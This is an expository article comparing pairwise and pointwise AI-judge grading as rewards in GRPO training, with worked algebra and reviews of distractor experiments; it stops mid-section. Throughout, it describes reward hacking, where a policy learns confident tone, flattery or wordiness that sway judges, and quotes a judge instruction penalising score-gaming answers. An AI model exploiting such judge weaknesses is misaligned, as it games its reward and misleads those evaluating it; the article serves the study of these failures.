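# Pairwise and pointwise grading by AI judges as rewards for training language models

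## The two grading protocols and how a verdict becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning is one of the later stages in building a language model. The model receives a prompt and writes an answer, a grader gives the answer a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and each answer it samples during training a rollout.

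A short program can grade some tasks, such as by checking the final line of a mathematics problem against the known solution or running code through its tests. No such program exists for an essay, a summary of a long document or open-ended research, so developers use a second language model, the judge, to do the grading. Training on the judge's grades is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that anyone who had the correct labels would use them instead of a judge. Judges are therefore mostly used where their mistakes are hardest to catch.

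An AI judge can grade answers pointwise or pairwise. In pointwise grading, which some papers call absolute or single-answer scoring, the judge reads one answer and gives it a score. In pairwise grading, it reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The choice of protocol affects which of the judge's errors influence the policy's training.

### What the judge receives and returns

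A pointwise prompt can be as short as this:

> Rate the answer to this task from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). Reply with one number.
> Task: … Answer: …

And a pairwise prompt:

> Which answer handles this task better? Reply A or B, or C for a tie.
> Task: … Answer A: … Answer B: …

As functions, with x for the prompt and y for an answer, the two protocols are:

- pointwise: (x, y) → a score s on a fixed scale
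- pairwise: (x, y_A, y_B) → A, B or tie

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) uses both protocols in this form, with a scale of 1 to 7 and a tie option. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a scale of 0 to 9 and does not let its pairwise judge declare a tie. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also defines the pairwise function without a tie.

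Prompts used in practice are longer because researchers add instructions to prevent problems they expect. Tripathi and colleagues tell the judge to ignore length in both of their prompts, but warn it against favouring an answer for its position only in the pairwise one. Liu and colleagues put start and end markers around each answer and instruct the judge to treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor.

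The warning about position is needed because a pairwise judge receives its two answers in a particular order. It can pick the first answer, then contradict itself by picking the first answer again after the two are swapped. A change of verdict caused only by the order of presentation is called an order effect. The usual precaution is to run each comparison in both orders and combine the results, as Tripathi and colleagues do. A pointwise judge sees only one answer, so it cannot make this mistake.

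In a hybrid protocol, the judge reads both answers in one prompt and writes a score for each. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) call this pairwise scoring in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. It is still a pairwise method because each score can depend on the other answer.

A pointwise score can be read in two ways. The simpler is to take the number the judge writes. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the judge produces a distribution over scores, and the written number is only a sample from that distribution or its most likely value. The alternative is to average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, Σ s·p(s). If the judge puts probability 0.6 on a score of 8, 0.3 on 7 and 0.1 on 9, the most likely score is 8, while the weighted average is 4.8 + 2.1 + 0.9 = 7.8.

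The difference matters most when two answers are close. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two short stories tie if judged by their most likely score, which is 5 on a five-point scale for both, but the first wins on weighted average, 3.84 to 3.31. Liu and colleagues use the weighted average as their training reward to better distinguish between answers.

This method requires access to the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial models withhold. It also helps less when the judge writes an explanation before scoring, because the explanation tends to concentrate the probability on one score. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a pointwise judge on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs with known preferences. With scores rescaled to 0–1, they measured an average standard deviation of 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. In pairwise grading, the probability of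 the token "A" can likewise replace a flat verdict for A.

### Two other things that go by the name "pairwise"

The word also turns up in two places that involve no comparing judge at all, and people often run them together with pairwise grading.

One is the scoring model that learns from comparisons. Human raters, or another model, mark which of two answers they prefer, and the scoring model learns to give every answer a single number r that accounts for those choices. The Bradley-Terry formula links the numbers to the choices. It supposes that each answer has a positive strength p and that A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r and simplifying gives

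P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, because only the difference between scores matters. The scale's zero point is therefore arbitrary.

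Comparisons are used here only to train the scoring model. When it grades rollouts, it reads one answer at a time, so its grading is pointwise. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in production, uses both pointwise and pairwise models. It starts two preference models from the same Llama 3.1 70B weights and trains both on the same preference data. One scores a single response, while the other reads two responses together and classifies which is better. The pointwise model's scores guide the reinforcement learning. Both models compute win rates during evaluation, partly to guard against a policy that has learned to score well with only one of them.

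A pointwise judge that writes critiques can also learn from comparisons, without human-assigned scores. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) samples several scores for the preferred answer and several for the rejected one, then rewards the judge for scores that rank the preferred answer higher.

"Pairwise" can also describe a loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small. Say raters gave two answers 8 and 6. A pointwise loss pulls the model's outputs towards 8 and 6 separately. A pairwise loss pulls the difference between the outputs towards 2, or only requires the first to exceed the second. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) examines when pairing numerical labels in this way helps, and describes earlier results as inconsistent, with better accuracy in mathematical reasoning, for instance, but no reliable gain on Atari games. Its findings concern how to fit a model to labels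 already collected, so they may not apply to pairwise grading, where a judge sees both answers while grading.

### GRPO and the advantage

Many of the training runs that compare the protocols use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, PPO, trains an extra network to predict the reward and compares each rollout's reward with that prediction. GRPO instead samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares each rollout's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need the extra network. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, and Liu and colleagues used groups of 8.

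The quantity that drives the update is the advantage:

advantage of rollout i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in the rollout gets this same number. Training makes those tokens more likely in that context if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains tool-using agents to act safely, gives this as a reason to prefer pairwise comparisons. Its pointwise judge returned only "appropriate" or "inappropriate", so a group whose rollouts all got the same label contributed no gradient, even if they differed a good deal in quality.

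Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so rewards of 8, 8, 8, 7 and 8, 8, 8, 1 produce exactly the same advantages. It also amplifies deviations more in lopsided groups. With pass-or-fail rewards, a group of eight that splits seven to one has a standard deviation of 0.33, so the division triples every deviation from the mean, while an even split has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the division only doubles them. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this as a bias that depends on how difficult the question is. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains the fix, known as Dr. GRPO, which still subtracts the mean from each reward but drops the division.

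### Turning comparisons into rewards

A pointwise score can go directly into the advantage formula. A pairwise verdict only compares two rollouts, but the formula needs a number for each, so whoever designs the training has to choose how to convert verdicts into numbers.

The simplest way to turn a pairwise verdict into a reward is to give the winner 1 and the loser 0. Kenton and colleagues did this in a side experiment on mathematics problems, where the judge saw two solutions from different rollouts and selected the better one. If GRPO received such a pair as a group of two, the advantages would always be +1 and −1, whether the winner was far better or the judge had chosen almost at random.

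For larger groups, the reward is commonly the win rate. The judge compares every pair of rollouts in the group, and each rollout's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Liu and colleagues train their pairwise policies this way. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* fills a grid with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and uses the row sums as rewards. A row sum is the win rate (with ties as half-wins) multiplied by the number of opponents, and GRPO's division cancels that factor. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the all-pairs win rate as a baseline for its method, which replaces the full set of comparisons with repeated tournaments.

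Each comparison without a tie produces exactly one win, so the group's average win rate is always one half, however good or bad the group is. Liu and colleagues write that the average is constantly zero, but that is true only after GRPO subtracts the mean. The reward curve therefore stays flat while the policy improves or deteriorates. Liu and colleagues tracked progress separately by comparing the policy with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues likewise do not treat their tournament rewards as a sign of convergence and rely on an outside benchmark.

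A fixed opponent can also supply the reward itself. The judge compares each rollout with one reference answer, and a win earns 1. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind, which compares the policy's answer with a high-quality reference and allows that the policy's answer may be better. The average reward is now informative, because it rises as more rollouts beat the reference. But ties are a problem again, because the advantages are zero whenever all rollouts in a group lose to the reference and earn 0, or all beat it and earn 1 because the policy has improved. In effect the comparison has become a pointwise score with two levels. The reference can also come from the group itself, so that it improves along with the policy. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tests a version that uses such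 a "pivot" rollout, alongside pointwise, ordinary pairwise and three-way grading.

### Four rollouts, graded both ways

For example, a pointwise judge might score four rollouts for one prompt, A to D, as 8, 8, 8 and 7. A pairwise judge comparing all six pairs of the same rollouts might prefer A to the other three, B to C and D, and C to D, which gives win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

The scores have a mean of 7.75. Three rollouts lie 0.25 above it and one lies 0.75 below, and the standard deviation is √(0.75/4) ≈ 0.433. The win rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.373. Dividing gives:

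| Rollout | Score | Advantage from score | Win rate | Advantage from win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.34 |
| B | 8 | +0.58 | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| C | 8 | +0.58 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| D | 7 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

These figures come from dividing the sum of squares by four, the group size. Some software divides by three instead, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. The score advantages would then be +0.50 and −1.50, and the win-rate advantages ±1.16 and ±0.39, but the pattern would be the same.

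The two columns agree about D but disagree about C. Training on scores reinforces C exactly as much as A, while training on win rates pushes C down. If A really is better than C, the pointwise scores miss that difference. If A, B and C are equally good and the pairwise judge separated them on tone, training on win rates strongly rewards tone, with a gap of 1.79 between A and C.

Each judge can produce advantages closer to the other's. If the weighted averages behind the scores 8, 8, 8, 7 were 8.2, 8.0, 7.9 and 7.1, the advantages would be +0.96, +0.48, +0.24 and −1.67, so A would lead C, though by much less than under win rates. If the pairwise judge has a tie option and calls A, B and C equal, the row sums are 2, 2, 2 and 0, and the advantages match the score column exactly. The row sums are also the same if A beats B, B beats C, C beats A and all three beat D. Such a cycle is called intransitivity,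 and it can't be distinguished from a three-way tie by the totals alone.

Without ties or cycles, though, the win-rate column contains +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for every group of four, even when the four responses are nearly identical. A pointwise judge can give all four near-copies an 8 and leave the policy unchanged, but a pairwise judge that must always pick a winner will change it unless its verdicts happen to cancel out.

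### Where each protocol might fail

A judging error that would only make a one-off evaluation less accurate can grow during training, because the policy produces more of whatever the judge scores too highly. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises this way while true quality stalls or falls.

The suspected weak points of pairwise grading are order effects and distractor features. A distractor feature is a trait that sways the judge despite being irrelevant to the stated criterion. Tripathi and colleagues define it by whether the verdict changes when an answer is altered without affecting how well it meets the criterion. Their examples are a confident tone, wordiness and flattery. Comparison might make this problem worse, because when two answers have equal merit, the judge can only tell them apart by irrelevant differences.

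The complaints about pointwise grading concern its scale. Answers of similar quality receive the same score. As the policy improves, more of its answers may reach the top score until the reward no longer separates them, a problem called saturation. The same score may also represent different quality across prompts, judge calls or stages of training, which is called scale drift. Yang and colleagues raise all three problems. Some of the drift is harmless under GRPO. If the judge is one point harsher on every answer to a given prompt, subtracting the group mean removes the difference. Subtraction does not help when the judge's harshness varies between calls within a group, and it cannot separate answers that the judge gave the same score.

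## What theory predicts about comparing and scoring

A little algebra is enough to predict many of the differences between the two protocols. Suppose the judge forms an impression u of each answer before giving a verdict, and that its impression of answer i is the sum of four parts:

u_i = q_i + w·f_i + c + e_i

The first part, q_i, is the answer's true quality. The second part is the distractor, where f_i is the amount of some irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, and w is the weight the judge gives it. The shift c is the same for every answer to a given prompt. For example, a judge that marks all poems harshly has a negative c on every request for a poem. The last part, e_i, is random noise.

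A pointwise judge rounds u_i to the nearest mark on its scale. A pairwise judge picks A if this difference is positive and B if it is negative:

u_A − u_B = (q_A − q_B) + w·(f_A − f_B) + (e_A − e_B)

An order effect would add a term in favour of whichever position the judge prefers. This section omits that term to keep the algebra short.

### Shifts shared by every answer to a prompt

The shift c cancels out of the pairwise difference, so a judge's harshness towards a whole prompt can't affect its comparisons. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) counts this among the advantages of asking people to compare. But comparisons, like Bradley-Terry scores and win rates, can't show whether the whole set is good or bad.

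GRPO removes the same shift from scores. Before rounding, subtracting the group mean gives

u_i − mean(u) = (q_i − mean(q)) + w·(f_i − mean(f)) + (e_i − mean(e))

and c is gone again. Immunity to prompt-level harshness is therefore a weak reason to prefer comparisons when the training algorithm is GRPO.

Rounding makes the cancellation imperfect. Suppose a judge scores in whole points and its impressions of two answers are 7.6 and 7.9, so both score 8. If the judge is 0.2 points harsher on this prompt, the impressions become 7.4 and 7.7, and the scores become 7 and 8. A shift of whole points does cancel, unless it would push a score past the end of the scale. On a scale that stops at 10, a judge that is three points too generous gives 10 to answers that deserve 7 and 9, and subtracting the scores can't recover the two-point difference.

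### Fitting scores or fitting differences

*Pointwise or Pairwise* works out what this kind of cancellation is worth when a developer fits a scoring function f to numerical labels for several answers to each prompt. Value regression fits the labels directly, by minimising the average of (f(x,a) − r)² over prompts x and answers a, where r is the label. Value-difference regression takes two answers to the same prompt and minimises the average of

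[(f(x,a) − f(x,a′)) − (r − r′)]²

The analysis assumes that the true average reward has the form

r*(x,a) = f*(x,a) + b*(x)

where f* is one of the functions the developer is choosing from and b* is an arbitrary shift that depends only on the prompt. In the judge equation, b* corresponds to c. Because b* can be anything, r* itself may lie outside the set of candidate functions. Write ε for the mean squared error of the best candidate as a predictor of r*.

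For a finite set of M candidates, the paper bounds the error in the predicted gaps between answers, which are all that matters for choosing the best one. Leaving out constant multipliers other than the 2, the bounds are:

- value regression: 2ε + [(F² + F·R)/N_x + σ²/N] · log(M/δ)
- value-difference regression: [F²/N_x + (σ² + F·R)/N] · log(M/δ)

N_x is the number of prompts, and N is the total number of labelled answers. F is the limit on the size of the candidates' outputs, R is the limit on the size of the labels, σ² is the noise variance of the labels, and δ is the probability that the bound fails.

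Taking differences removes the error ε, which more data never reduces in the first bound. It also divides the term F·R by the total number of answers instead of the number of prompts, so with eight answers per prompt the term is eight times smaller. The improvement can be large if the labels vary widely from prompt to prompt while the gaps between answers stay small. The paper also constructs a case in which value regression, once there are enough prompts, keeps choosing worse answers with high probability, while the probability that value-difference regression chooses perfectly approaches 1.

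For linear functions, which score an answer by a weighted sum of known features, neither method is always better. Differencing still removes the bias from b*, but it can discard useful information, in an amount that depends on the features. One of the paper's examples has a single prompt and a single feature, equal to 2 for a rare kind of answer and 1 for all others. The score is an unknown weight times that feature, so every label provides information about the weight. But two ordinary answers have the same feature value, so the difference between their labels is pure noise. If 1% of answers are rare, only about 2% of pairs are informative. Another example favors differencing. It has a feature that is present only for rare prompts and has the same value for every answer to such a prompt. Value regression has to estimate the feature's weight from few prompts, but differencing cancels the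 feature, so its weight doesn't need to be estimated.

The experiments show the same trade-off. In a simulation with 200 prompts and eight answers each, value regression made better choices without a prompt-level shift, but value-difference regression overtook it as the shift grew. In a test with language models, three existing reward models labelled Llama-3.2-3B's answers to 1,000 prompts, and both methods fitted linear scorers to the labels. Value-difference regression was significantly better for all three reward models once each training prompt had at least 64 labelled answers. With 512 answers per prompt, it reduced the loss from imperfect choices by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% for the three models.

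These results concern losses on numerical rewards, not judge prompts. Only the cancellation of prompt-level shifts carries over. For squared loss, fitting every difference within a prompt is equivalent to subtracting the prompt's mean from the labels and from the predictions, then fitting what is left. GRPO already does the same subtraction on rewards as its first step.

### What rounding hides

When a pointwise judge's impressions of two answers differ by less than one step of the scale, the answers receive different scores only if a rounding boundary lies between those impressions. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance of this is the gap divided by the step. On a scale with one-point steps, a gap of 0.2 points produces different scores 20% of the time and a tie 80% of the time. A pairwise judge without noise would detect the gap every time.

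Rounding hides a small gap between two answers' scores, whatever caused the gap. If one answer really is 0.2 points better, the pointwise judge usually misses an improvement that the policy could have learned from. The same rounding usually helps when the answers are equally good and one only sounds more confident, because the tie keeps training from rewarding the confident tone. Rounding may therefore explain both the frequent ties that people criticize in pointwise scores and the resistance to distractors that they praise.

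Rounding gives only partial protection, because it makes the bias less frequent but larger when it appears. The confident answer gets a higher score on 20% of prompts, and on those it leads by a full point, five times the gap in the judge's impression. Over many prompts, its average lead is 0.2 points, the same as without rounding.

The steps are usually coarser than the scale suggests. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 answers from 0 to 100. They found that the scale was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels, or a typical step of roughly 8 to 14 points, partly because the judges favoured multiples of five. A pass-or-fail verdict is the extreme case. In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) models it as a hidden score compared with a single cutoff. Stretching all the hidden scores away from the cutoff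 changes no verdict. Cole constructed 14 such stretches on mathematics and science answers, and all were undetectable with two grades but detectable with three. Cole recommends keeping at least three grades.

Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities, has the opposite effect. *TrustJudge* (2025) states as a theorem that taking the most likely score can give different distributions the same number, which loses information that the average preserves. Gondara and colleagues note that averaging would make even a pass-or-fail format effectively continuous. In the judge equation, averaging shrinks the rounding step almost to zero, so the judge can separate close answers but loses whatever protection the ties gave it.

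### How small gaps become large updates

Under GRPO, two tied answers can still contribute to the update if a third answer in their group scores differently. The group contributes nothing only when all its answers tie, because every advantage is then zero. If the judge's impressions of a group span 0.3 points and scores come in one-point steps, the chance of a complete tie is 70%, by the same boundary argument as for two answers.

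In the other 30% of groups, some answers score one point higher than the rest. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so that one point has a large effect. If seven of eight answers score s and one scores s + h, the higher score is 7h/8 above the mean and the standard deviation is √7·h/8. The higher-scoring answer's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, however small h is.

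*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the general formula for rewards with two values. If a share ρ of the group receives the higher reward, each of those answers has an advantage of √((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is again √7 when one answer in eight receives it. The absolute values of the advantages in such a group still add up to less than in an evenly split group, because the other seven answers each get only −0.38.

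Continuous scores rarely tie, so almost every group is exposed to this inflation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the result an "illusory advantage". When they trained image generators, the scoring models gave similar images nearly identical scores, and GRPO divided the small differences in score by a very small standard deviation. The scores rose during training while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark, depending on the scoring model.

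Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, make the argument for text. They write the reward as true utility plus noise with variance τ², so a group's rewards have a variance of about Var(utility) + τ². If the variance of utility within a group is 0.04 and the noise variance is 0.16, then 80% of the variance in the rewards is noise. Division doesn't change that percentage, but it gives this group as much influence on the policy as a group with large, real differences.

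They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a pointwise scoring model, with and without the division. Dropping the division raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the win rate on ArenaHard's creative-writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. It made little difference on mathematics with exact pass-or-fail rewards, as the argument implies. The evidence is only suggestive, since GPT-4o judged the text results and each method had a single training run.

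*Pref-GRPO* replaces the scores with win rates, which spread from 0 to 1 and so avoid a tiny denominator. But the spread comes from the format, as it did with the four rollouts. Without ties or cycles, the advantages of eight answers always run from +1.53 to −1.53, even if all eight are equally good. With scores, a developer can undo the inflation by dropping the division, after which the lone answer's advantage is 7h/8 and shrinks with h. Dropping the division doesn't solve the problem for win rates, because the advantages still run from +0.5 to −0.5 however close the answers are. With the division kept, win rates do limit the advantage of any one answer, in this case to 1.53, while scores allow up to 2.65.

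An arbitrary ranking does less harm if it results only from noise, because its effects on the policy tend to cancel out over many prompts. If the ranking depends on how confident the responses sound, every group of responses pushes the policy in the same direction.

One remedy is to ignore close calls. *ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which trains a generator of driving videos, counts a win only if the comparing model is more than 85% confident. Otherwise, neither candidate gets any reward from the comparison. This creates ties, as rounding does with scores, but has the advantage that a tie depends on the gap between the two candidates rather than on where a rounding boundary falls.

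Pairwise and pointwise grading are almost equivalent when GRPO uses groups of two answers. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between the two scores, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) likewise shows that the reward part of GRPO's objective reduces to a pairwise preference for groups of this size. The two kinds of grading still differ because a pointwise judge can give both answers the same score and grades each one without seeing the other.

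Gao and colleagues analyse another difference between scores and win rates, using GRPO without the division. Subtracting the group's mean score leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged, because an answer's score doesn't depend on the rest of the group. With win rates, each win is another answer's loss, so no policy can raise the group's average above one half, but GRPO still trains each answer to beat the others. If win rates are the whole reward, subtracting the mean changes only the size of the step. If a developer adds a separate reward, such as one for correct formatting, the comparison part counts K/(K − 1) times as much as intended in a group of K answers, or double for groups of two and 14% extra for groups of eight.

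### Whether comparing is less noisy

So far we have assumed that the pairwise judge forms a separate impression of each response and subtracts one from the other. Such a judge cannot outperform one that reports both impressions as unrounded scores, because comparing those scores gives the same verdicts.

People don't seem to work this way. Shah and colleagues gave online workers seven tasks in which they either estimated numbers or picked the larger of two. The researchers then turned the estimates into comparisons. Direct comparison had the lower error rate on all seven tasks, by widely varying margins. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% with direct comparison and 46% with estimates. For advertising taglines, where error meant disagreement between workers, the rates were 29% and 31%. Direct comparison was also faster on every task.

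A single comparison contains less information than a precise score, so lower noise alone does not make comparison the better method. Shah and colleagues proved that the error in estimating the items' qualities falls at the same rate under both methods as the number of judgments grows. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) concludes that the choice depends on the two noise levels and on how widely quality varies, not on the number of items or judgments. The theorem gives little practical guidance on how low the noise must be, because the upper and lower bounds for comparison in the 2014 paper differ by a factor of at least 400,000. That paper recommends measuring both kinds of noise on a few items with known answers.

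### Two explanations of distraction

If reading two answers together can change the noise, it might also change the weight w on distractors. This suggests two explanations for why a pairwise judge might be easier to distract.

If the rounding explanation is right, w is the same under both protocols. The judge favors a confident tone equally in each, but the resulting difference is small enough to disappear when scores are rounded, while it still affects a comparison.

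The side-by-side explanation is that w is larger when the judge reads both answers, because the contrast between them draws its attention. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) propose this in *The Comparative Trap*. They compare the judge to an interviewer who picks Alice over Bob for a research engineering job because she speaks more fluently, although Bob has stronger technical skills. They also cite psychological studies in which people who compared options directly focused on superficial features. In a related tendency, called distinction bias, people see two options as more different when evaluating them together than apart.

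For a plain and a confident version of the same answer, both explanations predict that the judge will tend to pick the confident one in a pairwise comparison and that its rounded scores will mostly tie. Weighted-average scores could distinguish the explanations because they remove the rounding. Suppose the judge's impression of each answer has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A distractor that adds 0.2 points then wins 61% of the time, and one that adds a full point wins 92%. If rounding alone explains the difference between the two methods, averaged scores should favour the confident version about as often as comparisons do. If side-by-side reading raises the distractor's effect from 0.2 points to 1, averaged scores should favour the confident version 61% of the time and comparisons 92%.

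Answers that clearly differ in quality give a sharper test of whether side-by-side reading changes the judge's preference. Suppose a plain answer is one point better than a more confident one. If the judge values the answers the same way in both formats, rounding can make their scores tie but can't reverse their order. So, apart from noise, whenever the comparison favours the worse answer, the scores must tie or favour it too. The two methods can favour different answers if side-by-side reading changes how much the judge values tone. For example, if a confident tone adds 0.4 points when the judge reads one answer and 1.4 when it reads two, the better answer leads by 0.6 on scores but loses the comparison by 0.4.

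| Test | If rounding explains it | If side-by-side reading explains it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal quality, rounded scores | Comparisons favour the distractor, scores mostly tie | The same |
| Equal quality, averaged scores | Scores favour the distractor about as often as comparisons do | Scores favour it less often |
| Distractor added to a clearly worse answer | Comparisons pick the worse answer only if scores tie or agree | Comparisons can pick the worse answer while scores favour the better one |

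Two results suggest that rounding can't be the whole explanation. Jeong and colleagues used averaged scores on deliberately misleading answers, and their pointwise judges were still misled less than the pairwise ones. Tripathi and colleagues added a confident tone to answers that broke formatting instructions, and found that pairwise accuracy fell sharply while pointwise accuracy changed little. Their equal-quality test is harder to interpret. They describe their scores as weighted by token probability, which should seldom make two scores identical, yet they define ties as identical scores and report that most pairs tied. Some rounding may therefore have happened before the scores were compared, in which case both explanations fit.

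## Experiments that plant irrelevant features in answers

A direct way to test whether irrelevant features distract a judge is to add one to an answer and check whether the verdict changes. Tripathi and colleagues did this for both pairwise and pointwise grading, with the same judges and answers. The altered answer has to meet the stated criterion exactly as well as the original, which is hard to ensure, and they used two sets of answers that handle this requirement differently.

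### Building the altered answers

The first set, IFEval-TweakSet, has 400 prompts adapted from IFEval, a benchmark of formatting rules that a program can check. Each prompt combines a question with three rules. One prompt asks for a summary of how to pay taxes in exactly three paragraphs, with certain keywords and with bullet points in one paragraph. The judge grades only how well the answer follows the rules.

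GPT-4 wrote a compliant answer to each prompt, then rewrote it with each of three distractors: assertiveness (a confident, authoritative tone), prolixity (longer and more complex wording) and sycophancy (flattery and heavy politeness). Tripathi and colleagues used a program to check compliance, but one of their printed examples breaks its prompt's rule. The prompt asks whether the Arctic is cold for most of the year and forbids the words "yes" and "no". The plain version obeys, but the assertive version includes "no place for the faint of heart" and "NO REAL WARMTH". A pairwise judge would be right to prefer the plain version here, and a pointwise judge would be wrong to score the two equally. It's unclear from one example how many of the 400 have this problem.

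The second set is MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, answers from six chatbots and human preferences between those answers. No program can check these answers, so the judge's verdict on the original pair serves as the baseline. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrites the losing answer to include a distractor, with instructions not to change any facts or numbers, even wrong ones. One original answer incorrectly states that 15 people boarded a bus, and the assertive version calls this "indisputable". The verdict counts as flipped if the judge then prefers the rewritten answer.

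The judges were Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 72 billion. The researchers combined each judge's probabilities for A, B and a tie across both orders of the answers. They left out GPT judges because GPT models had written or edited the answers, and because GPT judges had strong order effects that the researchers couldn't correct without token probabilities.

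### How often the verdicts flipped

On MT-Bench, pairwise verdicts flipped almost four times as often as pointwise ones. These are averages over the four judges:

| Distractor | Pointwise flips | Pairwise flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assertiveness | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Prolixity | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Sycophancy | 9.7% | 34.9% |

Larger judges weren't reliably better. Averaged over the distractors, the pairwise flip rate rose from 32.8% for the small Llama to 37.8% for the large one, but fell from 38.0% for the small Qwen to 32.3% for the large one.

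The three distractors flipped nearly the same share of comparisons, which is odd because flattery and dense academic prose have little in common. Part of the effect may come from the rewriting itself. Some of the original answers came from weak models such as Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B, and o3-mini may have made them read better whatever tone it was adding. A rewrite with no distractor would have measured this, but the experiment didn't include one. If the rewriting made some answers clearer, some of the pairwise flips were reasonable, and the pointwise scores failed to reflect the improvement.

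Random variation between judge calls probably explains little of the 35%, because Tripathi and colleagues read the judge's token probabilities instead of sampling a verdict, which avoids most of this noise. The noise can otherwise be considerable. When GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini repeated identical comparisons 50 times in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), an average of 13.6% of the verdicts disagreed with the majority.

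### Whether a low flip rate shows resistance

On IFEval-TweakSet, where the two answers are supposed to be equally good, the correct verdict is a tie. Pointwise judges usually gave one and pairwise judges almost never did, even though their prompt offered the option:

| Share of ties | Small Llama | Large Llama | Small Qwen | Large Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointwise | 84.6% | 93.2% | 86.5% | 88.0% |
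| Pairwise | 2.4% | 3.2% | 6.5% | 7.3% |

Ties can hide a distractor's effect on a pointwise judge, though Tripathi and colleagues take them as a sign that pointwise judges resist distractors. A judge that often ties will rarely flip its preference, even if a confident tone raises its scores. Suppose its scores for two answers are 6.6 and 6.2 before rounding, and 7 and 6 after. A confident rewrite then raises the weaker answer's unrounded score by 0.8, to 7.0. A pairwise judge with the same unrounded scores would now pick the rewritten answer. The pointwise judge gives both answers a 7, so the distractor has erased the better answer's lead without being counted as a flip.

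Without noise, a distractor worth up to one point can never flip the order of two whole-number scores. The losing answer starts at least one point behind and has to finish at least one point ahead, so its score must rise by at least two points. In a pairwise comparison, the same distractor flips the result whenever it is worth more than the original gap between the answers.

Ties in the baseline also affect the flip rate, because a tied pair has no losing answer to rewrite. Tripathi and colleagues don't report how many MT-Bench pairs tied at the start, or whether those pairs stayed in the total. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that 59.8% of pairs in a different experiment tied on separate scores, largely because the scores were coarse. If the same share of MT-Bench pairs had tied and stayed in the total, the 9% flip rate for separate scores would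 rise to 22% of the pairs that could flip. Comparisons would still look worse at 35%, but the gap between the protocols would be half as wide.

These objections apply only if the scores were whole numbers, because the order of two weighted averages could flip without a two-point jump. The high tie rates discussed in the previous section suggest that some rounding took place despite the probability weighting. Tripathi and colleagues give no rounding rule, but their formal definition restricts scores to whole numbers from 1 to 7.

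Alternatively, the judges may put nearly all their probability on 7, since every answer in this test obeys every rule. The scores would then tie at the top of the scale, where a confident tone can't raise them. Yagubyan's answers also scored near the top, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The mean gap between the two scores for a question was only 0.19 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges still picked winners when comparing answers.

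So the equal-quality test doesn't distinguish a judge that ignores tone from one whose liking for it doesn't show up in the score.

### Making worse answers sound confident

A better test compares answers that differ in quality. For each prompt in IFEval-TweakSet, GPT-4 also wrote answers that broke one, two or all three of the formatting rules, then made assertive versions of them. Tripathi and colleagues measured how often the two large judges ranked the plain, compliant answer above one that broke the rules.

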